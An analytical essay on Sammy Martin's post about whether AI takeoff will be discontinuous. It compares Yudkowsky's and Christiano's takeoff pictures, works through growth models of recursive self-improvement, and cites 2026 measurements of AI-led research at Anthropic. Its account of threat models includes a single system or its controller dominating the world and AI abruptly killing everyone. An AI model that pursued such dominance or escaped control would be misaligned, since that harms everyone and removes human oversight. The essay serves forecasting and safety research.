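# Sammy Martin's "Will AI Undergo Discontinuous Progress?": sudden jumps, fast growth and the intelligence explosion

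## The dispute and Martin's definitions

In debates about advanced AI, "takeoff" means the transition from AI roughly like today's, through artificial general intelligence (AGI), to AI far beyond human ability. AGI here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work humans do. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about what takeoff will look like, and they have often conflated whether AI capability will jump suddenly with whether it will grow fast. Sammy Martin's *Will AI Undergo Discontinuous Progress?* tries to separate the two questions. Martin, who has a master's degree in AI from Edinburgh, posted it on 21 February 2020 on LessWrong, a forum that has hosted much of the debate about AI risk, and on its more technical sister site, the AI Alignment Forum.

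Martin argues that the foundations of the case for worrying about AI had stayed the same, and that researchers had only grown less confident that takeoff would include a jump. Some observers thought the foundations themselves had changed.

### Two pictures of takeoff

The older picture comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014. It begins with a "seed AI", Yudkowsky's 1998 term for a system slightly better than humans at general problem-solving and therefore able to design a better AI, which designs a better one still. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and proponents of the picture expect it to produce an intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid growth in capability. In the typical story, as *Foom & Doom 1* retells it, a small team's system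 goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or maybe months, using very little computing power. The rest of the world has hardly changed by then, so whoever controls the system, or the system itself, can dominate everyone else.

Yudkowsky defended this view in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventions building on one another over decades. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thought the whole process could take anything from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one started counting.

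Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, set out the newer picture in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds". He agreed that progress would be explosive once AI passed human level, but disagreed about what would come before. He expected somewhat weaker AI to arrive first and push world economic growth to, say, 50% a year, some years before stronger AI pushed it to 100%. AGI would then arrive in a world that AI had already transformed. His later account of how things might go wrong also involves many AI systems rather than a single dominant machine. These systems gradually gain influence while pursuing things that people can measure, which are not quite what people want.

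### MacAskill's complaint

Four weeks before Martin's post, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, a long podcast interview with MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement. MacAskill said that very many people now worked on AI safety for reasons quite different from the Bostrom–Yudkowsky arguments, and that many of the most prominent "are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". This bothered him because he had relied heavily on one specific argument. If it failed, he wanted a properly worked-out replacement, and for Christiano's version he could find only a couple of blog posts by one person. Without such a case, he said, AI might matter as much as electricity or steel but, like steel, not be an existential risk.

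Martin replies that the old argument was always about what happens once AI reaches roughly human level, and that Christiano accepts it for that stage. The remaining dispute is about how AI will progress before then, so AI could approach an intelligence explosion gradually.

A defender of MacAskill might say, with some justification, that he seems to object to more than suddenness in the interview. He also objected that in the classic story a powerful agent takes a command too literally, whereas developers of machine-learning systems start with a weak system and can watch it as it improves. He mentioned MIRI's newer worry that training could produce a system whose goals differ from the ones it was trained on. Martin's distinction connects the two accounts of how capability grows, but it leaves open whether the two camps fear the same failure, and it does not supply the detailed public case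 that MacAskill was asking for. But MacAskill had claimed less than the passages Martin quotes suggest. When Wiblin described the new arguments as completely unrelated to the old, MacAskill replied that "they're not completely unrelated". His views have also changed since, and his 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind the podcast, has a section on how he was "wrong(ish)" about AI timelines.

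### What "discontinuous" and "fast" mean

Martin's definitions rest on the idea of a growth mode, a period in which growth follows a single pattern. Progress in AI is discontinuous if it switches to a new growth mode, which would show up as a step in either AI capability or its rate of change. Takeoff can be fast without a switch if growth within a single mode is hyperbolic or follows some other very fast-growing function.

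A step in the rate puts a corner in the capability curve, with no leap in capability itself. A mathematician would call a curve with a corner continuous, and Martin would not. (Work from 2021 narrowed the term, and a later section takes that up.)

Hyperbolic growth also needs a word of explanation. Under exponential growth a quantity doubles at regular intervals. Under hyperbolic growth the percentage growth rate itself rises as the quantity gets bigger, so the doublings come closer and closer together. In the simplest case the growth rate is proportional to size:

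dy/dt = ky², which gives y = 1/(k(T − t)).

Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight years, the next three take four, two and one, and the infinite series of doublings takes sixteen years in total. The formula reaches infinity at date T. No real quantity can become infinite, so some limit has to intervene, but until it does, the curve has no jumps or abrupt changes in slope.

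Martin's test case is world GDP over the last 10,000 years. On a scale of millennia, the Industrial Revolution "exploded out of nowhere". However, Martin classes the whole series as continuous but fast because it fits a hyperbolic pattern. He takes this usage from Christiano, who described AI as another, faster step in hyperbolic growth already under way, without a discontinuity even in the growth rate.

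World output fits a hyperbola only loosely. Daniel Kokotajlo, reviewing its history for the research group AI Impacts, notes that output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had declined over the two centuries before. Martin's use of "fast" is also odd when applied to these figures. It describes the growth formula, so an economy that takes three centuries to double counts as fast if it is on the early part of a hyperbola, even though someone living through the period might see almost no change.

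### The objection about scale

One commenter under the post doubted that the distinction describes anything in the world, because how smooth a change looks depends on the scale. Up close, every event in a computer is a smooth interaction between an electron and a silicon atom, while from far enough away, the passage from hominids with pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instantaneous. The commenter imagined a program that gains total power within a millisecond of being run, and asked what evidence could settle the matter if somebody insisted that this was a continuous improvement, only a very quick one.

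Martin answered that "continuous" is a high-level description meaning that existing trends continue, so it is more useful for making predictions than for understanding the past. He would call the millisecond case discontinuous if it came out of a world like the present one. If near-human systems had first spent a year or two automating most tasks, and had then become frighteningly capable over a couple of weeks, he thought the same ending might count as continuous. He also suggested looking for evidence in how the systems work. If some AIs stop after making a few improvements to their successors, while others keep finding more, progress has been discontinuous.

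Appealing to trends deals with the electron example, but then whether a change counts as discontinuous depends on which trend one picks. Martin partly concedes this, calling it "an additional wrinkle". For example, a paper by Hanson treats long-term growth in world GDP as a sequence of exponential modes. On that reading, the Industrial Revolution was a switch from one mode to another, and so a discontinuity by Martin's definition. If growth is instead treated as hyperbolic, the Industrial Revolution was not a discontinuity by the same definition.

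The same problem affects forecasts about AI. Martin quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that growth used to accelerate because more wealth meant more food, more people and so more researchers, but that this link has since broken. AI might restore the link, because money could buy AI researchers directly. A forecaster who extrapolates from ten thousand years of growth would then see AI as a return to trend, while one who extrapolates from recent decades would see a break.

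AI Impacts faces the same choice in its historical work. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures discontinuities against an extrapolation of past progress, and choosing the extrapolation takes judgment. It deals separately with cases where a metric first rises from zero, since there is no earlier progress to compare them with.

Whether progress looks discontinuous depends as much on the choice of metric as on the choice of trend. The Astral Codex Ten essay imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports some improvement on a benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, society is transformed. Anyone who later finds the right measure will see a steady rate throughout. In the chat log published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argues similarly that an hour before the first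 nuclear pile went critical, there was an almost critical pile that gave no useful power. People who study discontinuities do not all mean the same thing by the term. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in a reply reproduced in *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, says she usually means one system doing much better than an earlier system, not a jump during the training of a single one.

So the distinction is relative, but a critic of the objection could fairly say that it is still meaningful, because two forecasters who name their metric and trend in advance can disagree about whether AI will leave that trend, and one of them will be wrong. They cannot settle the disagreement by choosing a curve afterwards. Martin's other criterion is whether slightly weaker systems fizzle out where slightly stronger ones do not. This criterion is more robust because it needs no historical trend, but nobody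 can apply it until there are such systems to examine.

### Shape, steepness and clock time

A June 2020 follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, written after discussions with Martin, divided the matter further into shape, steepness and clock time. Shape is whether the curve of progress breaks from its past trend. Steepness is how sharply the curve climbs, with or without a break. Clock time is how many months or years a stretch of progress takes.

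Any of these can occur without the others. Capability might jump once and then grow slowly, leaving AGI decades away. Fast growth can take longer than slow growth if it has much further to go. Continuous growth can still finish before a legislature has time to respond. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this last case to Mount Everest, where every point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

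Clock time needs its own column because much of the practical worry is about it. People need months or years to notice a danger, agree on a response and carry it out, and they cannot work out from the shape of a curve how much time they have.

### Christiano's test and the word "slow"

Christiano called his own view "slow takeoff" and tested it by whether world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of nearly 3% a year. A four-year doubling requires about 19% annual growth, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. The four-year doubling has to finish before the one-year doubling starts, because any growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years that contain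 it.

This does not quite test for continuity in Martin's sense. The simple hyperbola above passes, since its four-year doubling comes well before its one-year doubling. But a steeper hyperbola, on which each doubling takes less than a quarter as long as the one before, fails even though it has only one growth mode.

Another question is whether GDP is the right measure. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but makes up too little of the economy to affect total output until it is close to transformative. Christiano's test would class that takeoff as fast. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more broadly that world GDP is overrated as a measure of both timelines and takeoff speeds. Yudkowsky expects the test to fail for a different reason. In his exchange with Christiano, he said he mainly expected growth of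 about 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, partly because regulation would keep weaker systems from spreading through the economy in time.

The term "slow takeoff" has also caused confusion. In 2024 the LessWrong writer Raemon published *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. Raemon had long assumed that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time, and feared that policymakers would make the same mistake. In Christiano's picture, AI helps to build better AI throughout, so a smooth takeoff might finish sooner than a sharp one, in which AI contributes little until near the end. Raemon proposed using "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead. One reader replied that, unlike Raemon, they had always taken "fast" to mean the slope of the curve.

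Yudkowsky does not accept that slow takeoff brings earlier effects. He called Christiano's phrasing disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect AI's large effects to come later. Both claims can be true, since they rest on different assumptions. If AGI is equally hard to build in either case, early help from AI brings the date forward. But people who expect a smooth path often think AGI is harder to build, and that can delay it by more than the early help speeds it up. Raemon claimed only a weak expectation about the average case, which is enough to show that "slow" is a bad name for the view but not that a smooth takeoff will come first.

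## Why an intelligence explosion need not begin with a jump

The reasoning behind Yudkowsky's seed AI goes back to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual activity, and that a clever enough machine would do it better than people.

In *Will AI Undergo Discontinuous Progress?*, Martin argues that because people do AI research, an AI that matched them in every relevant skill could do it too, and capability would then grow very fast. In 2020, when Martin was writing, more effort and computing power usually produced only modest gains, so the rate of progress has to rise a great deal at some point between then and AGI.

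The argument establishes only that the rate of progress is slow at the start and fast at the end, not how it changes in between. The rate might climb a little every year as AI goes from being slightly useful to researchers to being very useful, or it might stay flat until AGI and then leap. Predicting the leap requires the further premise that AI research has a capability threshold, where AI gains little from further improvement just below it and a great deal just above it.

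The argument in Yudkowsky's 2008 essay can't replace this premise, because it concerns what happens after AI has taken over the research. He wrote that once an AI does its own research, its improvements should either peter out or run away, and that only an unlikely law of diminishing returns would steer it through "the soft takeoff keyhole" between the two. Someone could accept all of this and still expect AI to take over the research one task at a time, over several years.

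Martin made the same point with a diagram from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's curve steepens at two places, first when AI reaches the human baseline and again at the "crossover", where most of the AI's improvement starts to come from its own work. Martin added a red curve that bends upwards steadily from long before the baseline and has almost the same slope as Bostrom's once AI is superhuman.

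### What the old and new arguments share

This is the basis of Martin's answer to MacAskill. The old argument makes AGI a sufficient condition for very fast growth but not a necessary one, so Christiano can accept it and still expect great changes before AGI. Martin quotes Christiano's 80,000 Hours interview, in which Christiano described "rough agreement" among safety researchers that progress will have "probably exploded" by the time human-level AI exists.

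Martin also illustrates this with a thought experiment in which somebody drops a superhuman seed AI into a world with no other AI. Christiano's view is consistent with Yudkowsky's prediction that it would improve itself recursively, but Christiano doesn't expect the first such system to arrive in a world like that.

This seems right as an account of how the two sets of arguments are related, but it is weaker as reassurance. Christiano was reporting agreement among people who work on AI safety, many of whom do so because they found the argument convincing. A sceptic who thinks new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them would reject the step from AGI to very fast growth, and Martin's answer offers no new reason to accept it.

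### From Yudkowsky's equation to Martin's

In June 2020 Martin turned the argument into a small mathematical model, in a post called *Modelling Continuous Progress*. It starts from an equation in Yudkowsky's 2008 writing. Yudkowsky supposed that computer speed grows exponentially with the amount of research time that goes into it, so that speed is e^y, where y is research time as the researchers experience it. Human brains run at a constant speed, so for human researchers y is just calendar time. If the researchers run on the computers they are designing, every gain in speed gives them more research time per year:

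dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(T − t).

Computer speed is then 1/(T − t), which is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at date T.

Bostrom wrote the rate of improvement as the effort applied to a system divided by its "recalcitrance", meaning how strongly it resists improvement. Let the outside world apply a constant effort c. If intelligence I is already growing exponentially under constant effort, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/I, and so

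dI/dt = cI.

Once the system can work on itself, it adds its own intelligence to the effort, which becomes c + I:

dI/dt = cI + I².

The two versions are more similar than they look. In Yudkowsky's version, the speed v = e^y obeys dv/dt = v², which is Bostrom's equation with only the extra term.

Both men have the change happen all at once, when the first AGI starts work. Martin kept Bostrom's equation and made the change gradual:

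dI/dt = cI + s·f(I)·I², where f(I) = 1/(1 + e^(−d(I − I_AGI))).

Here f is the fraction of the system's intelligence that it can usefully apply to improving itself. Martin assumes that self-improvement develops like most other technologies, so f follows an S-shaped logistic curve from near 0 to near 1. It passes one half at I_AGI, the level of intelligence that counts as AGI. The constant c is still the outside effort. The constant s sets the overall strength of self-improvement. When s = 0 there is none, and when s is above 1 the AI contributes more than its intelligence alone would suggest.

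The last constant, d, sets how suddenly self-improvement arrives. If d is infinite, f jumps from 0 to 1 at I_AGI and the result is Bostrom's scenario. If d is small, f rises over a wide range of capability. At d = 0 the formula would fix f at one half everywhere, but Martin's code sets f to 0 instead, to represent a world without self-improvement.

So suddenness and strength can be varied independently in the model. The model also reveals a gap in Martin's definition of discontinuity as a switch to a new growth mode. When s is above 0, both the sharp and the gradual versions move from exponential growth to something close to hyperbolic growth, which is a new mode. Only the sharp version has a step in the rate of progress, so the step must be what makes it discontinuous.

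### A worked example

Martin's main example sets s = 5, c = 1 and I_AGI = 3, with I starting at 1. In the sharp case only outside effort counts at first, so I = e^t, and AGI arrives at t = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. After that dI/dt = I + 5I², and the time left until the formula reaches infinity is

∫ dI/(I + 5I²), from 3 to infinity, = ln(16/15) ≈ 0.065.

The gradual case, with d = 0.5, has no tidy solution but is easy to solve numerically. The first three doublings take about 0.22, 0.09 and 0.03 units of time.

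To turn these units into years, Martin made what he called the "irresponsible assumption" that the model describes the world economy. With outside effort alone, I doubles every 0.69 units. He set that equal to the economy's current doubling time, which he put at a bit over 23 years, so one unit is about 33 years. The second column below shows the doublings he reported, which do not match the parameters he gave.

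| Path | Martin's reported doublings (years) | Equations with I_AGI = 3 | Equations with I_AGI = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (d = 0.5) | 9, 4, 1 | 7, 3, 1 | 9, 4, 1 |
| Sharp (infinite d) | 23, 23, 1 | 23, 14, 1 | 23, 23, 1 |

The mismatch is easy to see in the sharp case. If AGI is at 3, it arrives partway through the second doubling, from 2 to 4. The economy takes about 13.5 years to grow from 2 to 3 and six months to grow from 3 to 4, so the second doubling takes 14 years. The first two doublings can take 23 years each only if AGI is at 4 or above. Setting I_AGI = 4 reproduces all six of Martin's figures, so the post most likely misstates that one parameter.

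Martin built the example to see whether a gradual path would pass Christiano's test, which requires output to double over a full four years before it first doubles in one year. His conclusion still holds after the correction. With I_AGI = 3, the gradual path passes. The sharp path fails because output grows by only about 19% in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

The result is sensitive to d, however. At d = 3 self-improvement still arrives smoothly, but output grows by a little under 60% in those four years, so the path fails the test. At least with these settings, which Martin described as "fairly random", self-improvement must arrive very gradually as well as continuously to pass.

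### Why the gradual path reaches AGI first

With I_AGI = 3, the gradual path reaches AGI at t ≈ 0.28 and the sharp path at 1.10 (about 9 and 36 years). The gradual path gets there sooner because it has some help from self-improvement at every level below AGI, while the sharp path has none. Above AGI, the sharp path is faster because its f is already 1, while f on the gradual path is still rising. The gradual path therefore takes about 0.084 units to get from AGI to infinity, against 0.065 for the sharp path, but this difference is much smaller than its head start.

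But most of the 27-year gap comes from where the two paths begin. At d = 0.5 and I = 1, f is already 0.27, so the gradual economy starts growing at about 7% a year and the sharp one at 3%. At d = 3 the starting rates are almost equal, and the gradual path still reaches AGI first, after 0.78 units (26 years) instead of 1.10 (36 years). In Martin's model, then, continuous progress does bring AGI sooner, as he claims, but by much less than the example suggests. This result also depends on keeping c, s and I_AGI the same.

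### Rounds of improvement take time

For any s above 0, Martin's equation reaches infinity at a finite date. In August 2026, the research organisation Forethought published *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper on how much of this behaviour comes from the choice of equation.

If capability A grows at rate g(A), the time it takes to rise from its starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/g(A). The integral is finite if g(A) = A², as in Bostrom's extra term. If g(A) = A·log A, the integral is infinite and capability grows as an exponential of an exponential, which eventually overtakes every ordinary exponential but is finite on every date. If self-improvement added a term proportional to I instead of I², Martin's model would only settle into a faster exponential.

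The paper's second and more important point is that real AI systems improve in rounds, because somebody, or some AI, has to design, train and test a successor before the successor can do any research. Differential equations instead treat improvement as continuous, with each gain immediately helping to produce the next. The paper calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds cannot get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any period, and capability stays finite however much each round adds. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of two years, one year, six months and so on shrink quickly enough, because infinitely many of them fit into four years, but rounds that shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not.

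According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software that surrounds a fixed model, but their gains probably run out soon. Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

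Setting a minimum length for each round of improvement makes a large difference in Martin's sharp case. On his scale, the equation reaches infinity about 2.1 years after AGI. Suppose instead that improvement comes in six-month rounds, each adding what the equation would give at the capability reached so far. Two years after AGI, I is then about 10, compared with about 47 in the original version, which reaches infinity seven weeks later. After three more rounds, I is nearly 180 in the slower version. That is still an explosion by any ordinary standard, but I remains finite at every date.

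"Will AI Undergo Discontinuous Progress?" presents a four-phase course as plausible, and none of the phases needs to begin with a jump. Capability first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. The growth rate then climbs as AI shortens each round of improvement. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually it levels off.

Long rounds of improvement can still feel like a jump. If each round takes months and brings a large gain, people outside the laboratory see only the large gains. The paper counts this among the dangers, because society would have no chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. Martin would presumably call the progress continuous if the gains followed an established trend, but there would still be no slightly weaker system to study first.

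The paper also warns that, without strong assumptions about the underlying equation, no finite run of measurements can show whether growth is hyperbolic. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% looks like the start of a hyperbola, but it also fits e^(0.05t²), which never reaches infinity.

### How far automation had gone by 2026

In 2020, the idea that AI would contribute to its own improvement well before AGI was an assumption. In September 2026 Anthropic, the leading AI developer that makes the Claude models, published figures on its own use of AI in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude led about 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

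The Chinese technology news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated how automated it was. Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervised. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration with AI or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

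Steady improvement in the underlying ability can produce what looks like a jump, from under 1% to 26% in six months, because the percentage counts tasks that have passed a cut-off, and many tasks can pass it at about the same time. AI was also doing most of the coding before it was leading much of the research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% by May 2026. Claude rated Claude's work for the September estimate, so a bias in the grader could move the 26% in either direction.

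Martin's equation, however, depends on how much faster research goes, and a company might automate a quarter of its tasks without speeding up at all if the delays were elsewhere. The evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks between August and October examining how much Anthropic's research had accelerated. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October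 2026* (2026).

Putting these numbers into Martin's model gives a very rough estimate of AI's contribution. If METR's measure behaves like the logarithm of I, a doubled pace with 80% of the increase due to AI means that AI adds about two-thirds as much as everything else combined. Bostrom's crossover comes when the two contributions are equal, and AI had got this far towards it without doing any of the measured work entirely by itself. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 0.08 for the lowest estimate of the pace and about 1.1, just past the crossover, for the highest.

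Even the low figure counts against the simplest version of the jump, in which AI adds nothing to its own progress until it reaches human level. One reader of Martin's original post had pictured something similar, in which an AI somewhat worse than a good research team would keep reinventing things people already have, such as linear regression, and takeoff would begin only when it caught up with the best teams. In practice, Anthropic gave Claude the parts of research it could already do, and people did the rest. If those remaining parts are what holds research back, progress might still speed up abruptly when AI can do them too.

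## Is there reason to expect a jump?

An abrupt speed-up depends on AI research having a capability threshold. Martin argues in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* that nobody has given a good reason to expect one. He makes three claims: people can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology slightly earlier, human evolution is poor evidence about AI research, and no clear argument from the nature of intelligence favours a threshold.

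### Slightly worse, slightly earlier

The core idea of Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* (2018) is that a worse version of something usually comes before a better one. As Martin puts it, if you can do something well in a year, you can usually do it slightly less well in 0.9 years. Most technologies combine many small inventions. Each may go quickly from not working to working, but a product that lacks a few of them is usually still somewhat useful, so overall usefulness rises smoothly with effort.

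Martin uses guns as an example of ordinary technological progress. The 15th-century arquebus was easier to use than a crossbow and did more damage, but it was slower to fire and much less accurate. Muskets and then rifles followed. Progress sped up greatly during the Industrial Revolution, but there was still no sudden leap.

Martin allows for exceptions where few people are working on a problem. The Wright brothers tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out how to control an aircraft, all in a fairly short time. Martin thinks they could jump so far ahead mostly because hardly anyone else was trying, though flight also has few useful stages between staying on the ground and leaving it.

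Martin treats nuclear weapons as a purer case of physics causing a jump, because a chain reaction needs several breakthroughs at once. He gives the example of a project that has enriched uranium but can't simulate an implosion, so the metal is useless. This is a poor example, since the Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another and needed no implosion. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* thinks people give physics too much credit, because the bomb also depended on a huge expansion of uranium and plutonium production.

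AGI would be so valuable that Martin doesn't expect people to neglect it as they neglected flight. If AI progress does jump, the most likely reason is therefore something like the nuclear case, where the parts are worth little until they are combined.

Yudkowsky's main objection, in the chat log Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is that a nearly complete technology doesn't necessarily have nearly the same effect as the finished one. A precursor with 19 of the 20 critical insights doesn't necessarily have 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to earlier AI technology but still broke the trend in Go performance. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

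### How often technologies jump

Examples like these are easy to pick for either side. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last updated substantially in 2020, tried to count jumps more systematically. It measures them in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / past progress per year − years since the last value.

Suppose a quantity has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. At 2 units a year, that 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years of progress at the old rate.

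AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers usually extrapolated past progress as a straight line or an exponential. They counted jumps of more than ten years' expected progress and called those of at least a hundred years "large". They called a jump "robust" if they judged by eye that it clearly broke an established trend.

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and studied 38 trends in 21 areas. It found 88 jumps of more than ten years, 39 of them large. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends (32%). The researchers had gone looking for jumps, so the share for technology in general is probably much lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a quicker survey of 50 technologies that found big jumps in 12. Its author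 guessed that about four of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, and thought even that might be too many.

Martin is right that jumps are unusual, but they are not negligible. Large, robust jumps contributed on average 14% of total progress in the trends AI Impacts studied. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that jumps had turned out to be more common than she previously thought. Martin also says that people who expect a jump don't face a "colossal burden of proof".

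The study is also relevant to his three examples. For about a thousand years, explosives had ranged from half to twice the power of TNT per unit of weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, although they weren't clearly cheaper for the same explosive power. AI Impacts found that breech-loading rifles hadn't caused a jump in the firing rate of guns.

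The measure can't test Martin's claim about the Wright brothers, because there was no earlier record of powered flight to extrapolate. Airspeed records after 1903 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump in 1956. But the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, put the speed at which a military payload could cross the ocean about 350 years ahead of its trend. Grace explains that planes had been getting faster for years but couldn't compete with ships on this route until they could fly about 1,600 miles, and by then they were about four times as fast as ships.

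This supports Yudkowsky, because steady progress in the parts produced a sudden change in the result. But the change was less surprising to anyone watching the parts. Grace points out that people could have predicted the first intercontinental missiles' effect on transatlantic speed from the progress of rockets.

### Chimpanzees and humans

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that evolution had already produced one such jump. Humans share about 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more. He thought this "lightly suggests" a threshold in general intelligence, where adding one last part makes the whole system far more powerful.

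Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so quite simple changes might have made them much better at all three. AI developers do select for usefulness, and can make such improvements along the way. AI Impacts adds that humans may owe their success less to individual intelligence than to groups that share inventions through language.

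Martin accepts this reply and compares human intelligence to flight, where a burst of effort followed a long period with very little. Comparing humans with chimpanzees would show a threshold only if evolution had selected for intelligence about equally strongly all along, and he sees no evidence that it had.

Christiano went further and argued that evolution supports continuity, because evolution can't redesign a brain from scratch and so must have found a gradual path to general intelligence. Martin finds this weak because the gradual path may not be the easiest one, and if evolution and AI research are as different as Christiano says, there is little reason to expect AI developers to follow it.

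Yudkowsky's 2021 answer is harder to deal with. Whatever evolution was selecting for, it needed few extra genes to turn something like a chimpanzee into something that could build a nuclear plant, so there must be designs in which a small change produces very broad ability. Christiano's reply explains why evolution might have missed easier gains, but doesn't show that those gains existed. *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* presents a thought experiment in which monkeys are bred for their progress towards a technological civilisation. It leans slightly towards the view that their progress would be about as uneven as humans' was.

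I would put more weight on human evolution than Martin does, if only as evidence that such a design is possible.

AI developers may still build many useful systems of other kinds before they find that design. Yudkowsky grants that progress should look at least somewhat different when people aim for generality. He also grants that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small corrections, goes further in that direction than evolution did.

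### Is there a last missing piece?

The remaining dispute is about how AGI will work, which is hard to settle before anyone has built it. Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked whether the path to AGI consists of many small advances or a few large ones, in which researchers suddenly learn to do something new and can use their existing computing power much more effectively. He compared the two camps to people arguing about a nuclear bomb before they understood nuclear physics, with one side picturing an improved TNT and the other a small sun.

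Christiano argued that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky answers that feedback loops don't work so smoothly, and that there is a huge gap between a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and one of 1.001. The factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Over 10,000 generations, a factor of 1.001 multiplies the number of neutrons by about 22,000, while 0.999 divides it by about as much.

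But the explosion is sudden only because neutron generations are extremely short. If each round of AI self-improvement took six months, 10,000 rounds would take 5,000 years, and nobody would notice the difference between the two factors for a very long time. For AI to jump in this way, its returns would have to rise steeply at the threshold or the rounds would have to be very short, and the neutron example gives no reason to expect either.

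Intelligence might also be simple enough for one insight to produce most of it. AI Impacts replies that few of the many simple things people have invented caused jumps, though it considers the wider question open.

Martin suggested making the dispute more concrete by listing what AI still lacked. He took four items from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*: human-like language comprehension, cumulative learning, discovering new sets of actions, and managing one's own mental activity. He then imagined an AI that was good at the first three but poor at the last. Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable compared with an AI that had all four, while MIRI would expect it to be much less capable. Martin's intuition was closer to Christiano's, but he didn't know how seriously to take it.

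By 2026 there was some evidence that incomplete AI can be useful. Models are probably still weak at cumulative learning, since a released model normally keeps the same parameters from one job to the next and can carry lessons forward only in notes and files. Yet they are very useful. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mozilla considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks.

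This counts against the idea that AI will be of little use until every piece is in place. It doesn't show how much more capable a complete system would be, which is the other half of Martin's comparison. Yudkowsky had also accepted that AI might be profitable before the final step, but thought this wouldn't change the eventual outcome.

### Measuring AI's own record

Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, are a partial test of what happens when developers add a missing ability. They work through a problem at length before answering, so to some extent they manage their own mental activity.

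Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change in four measures of progress. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The others were an index of mathematical ability, an index based on a set of coding problems called WeirdML V2, and METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the later data.

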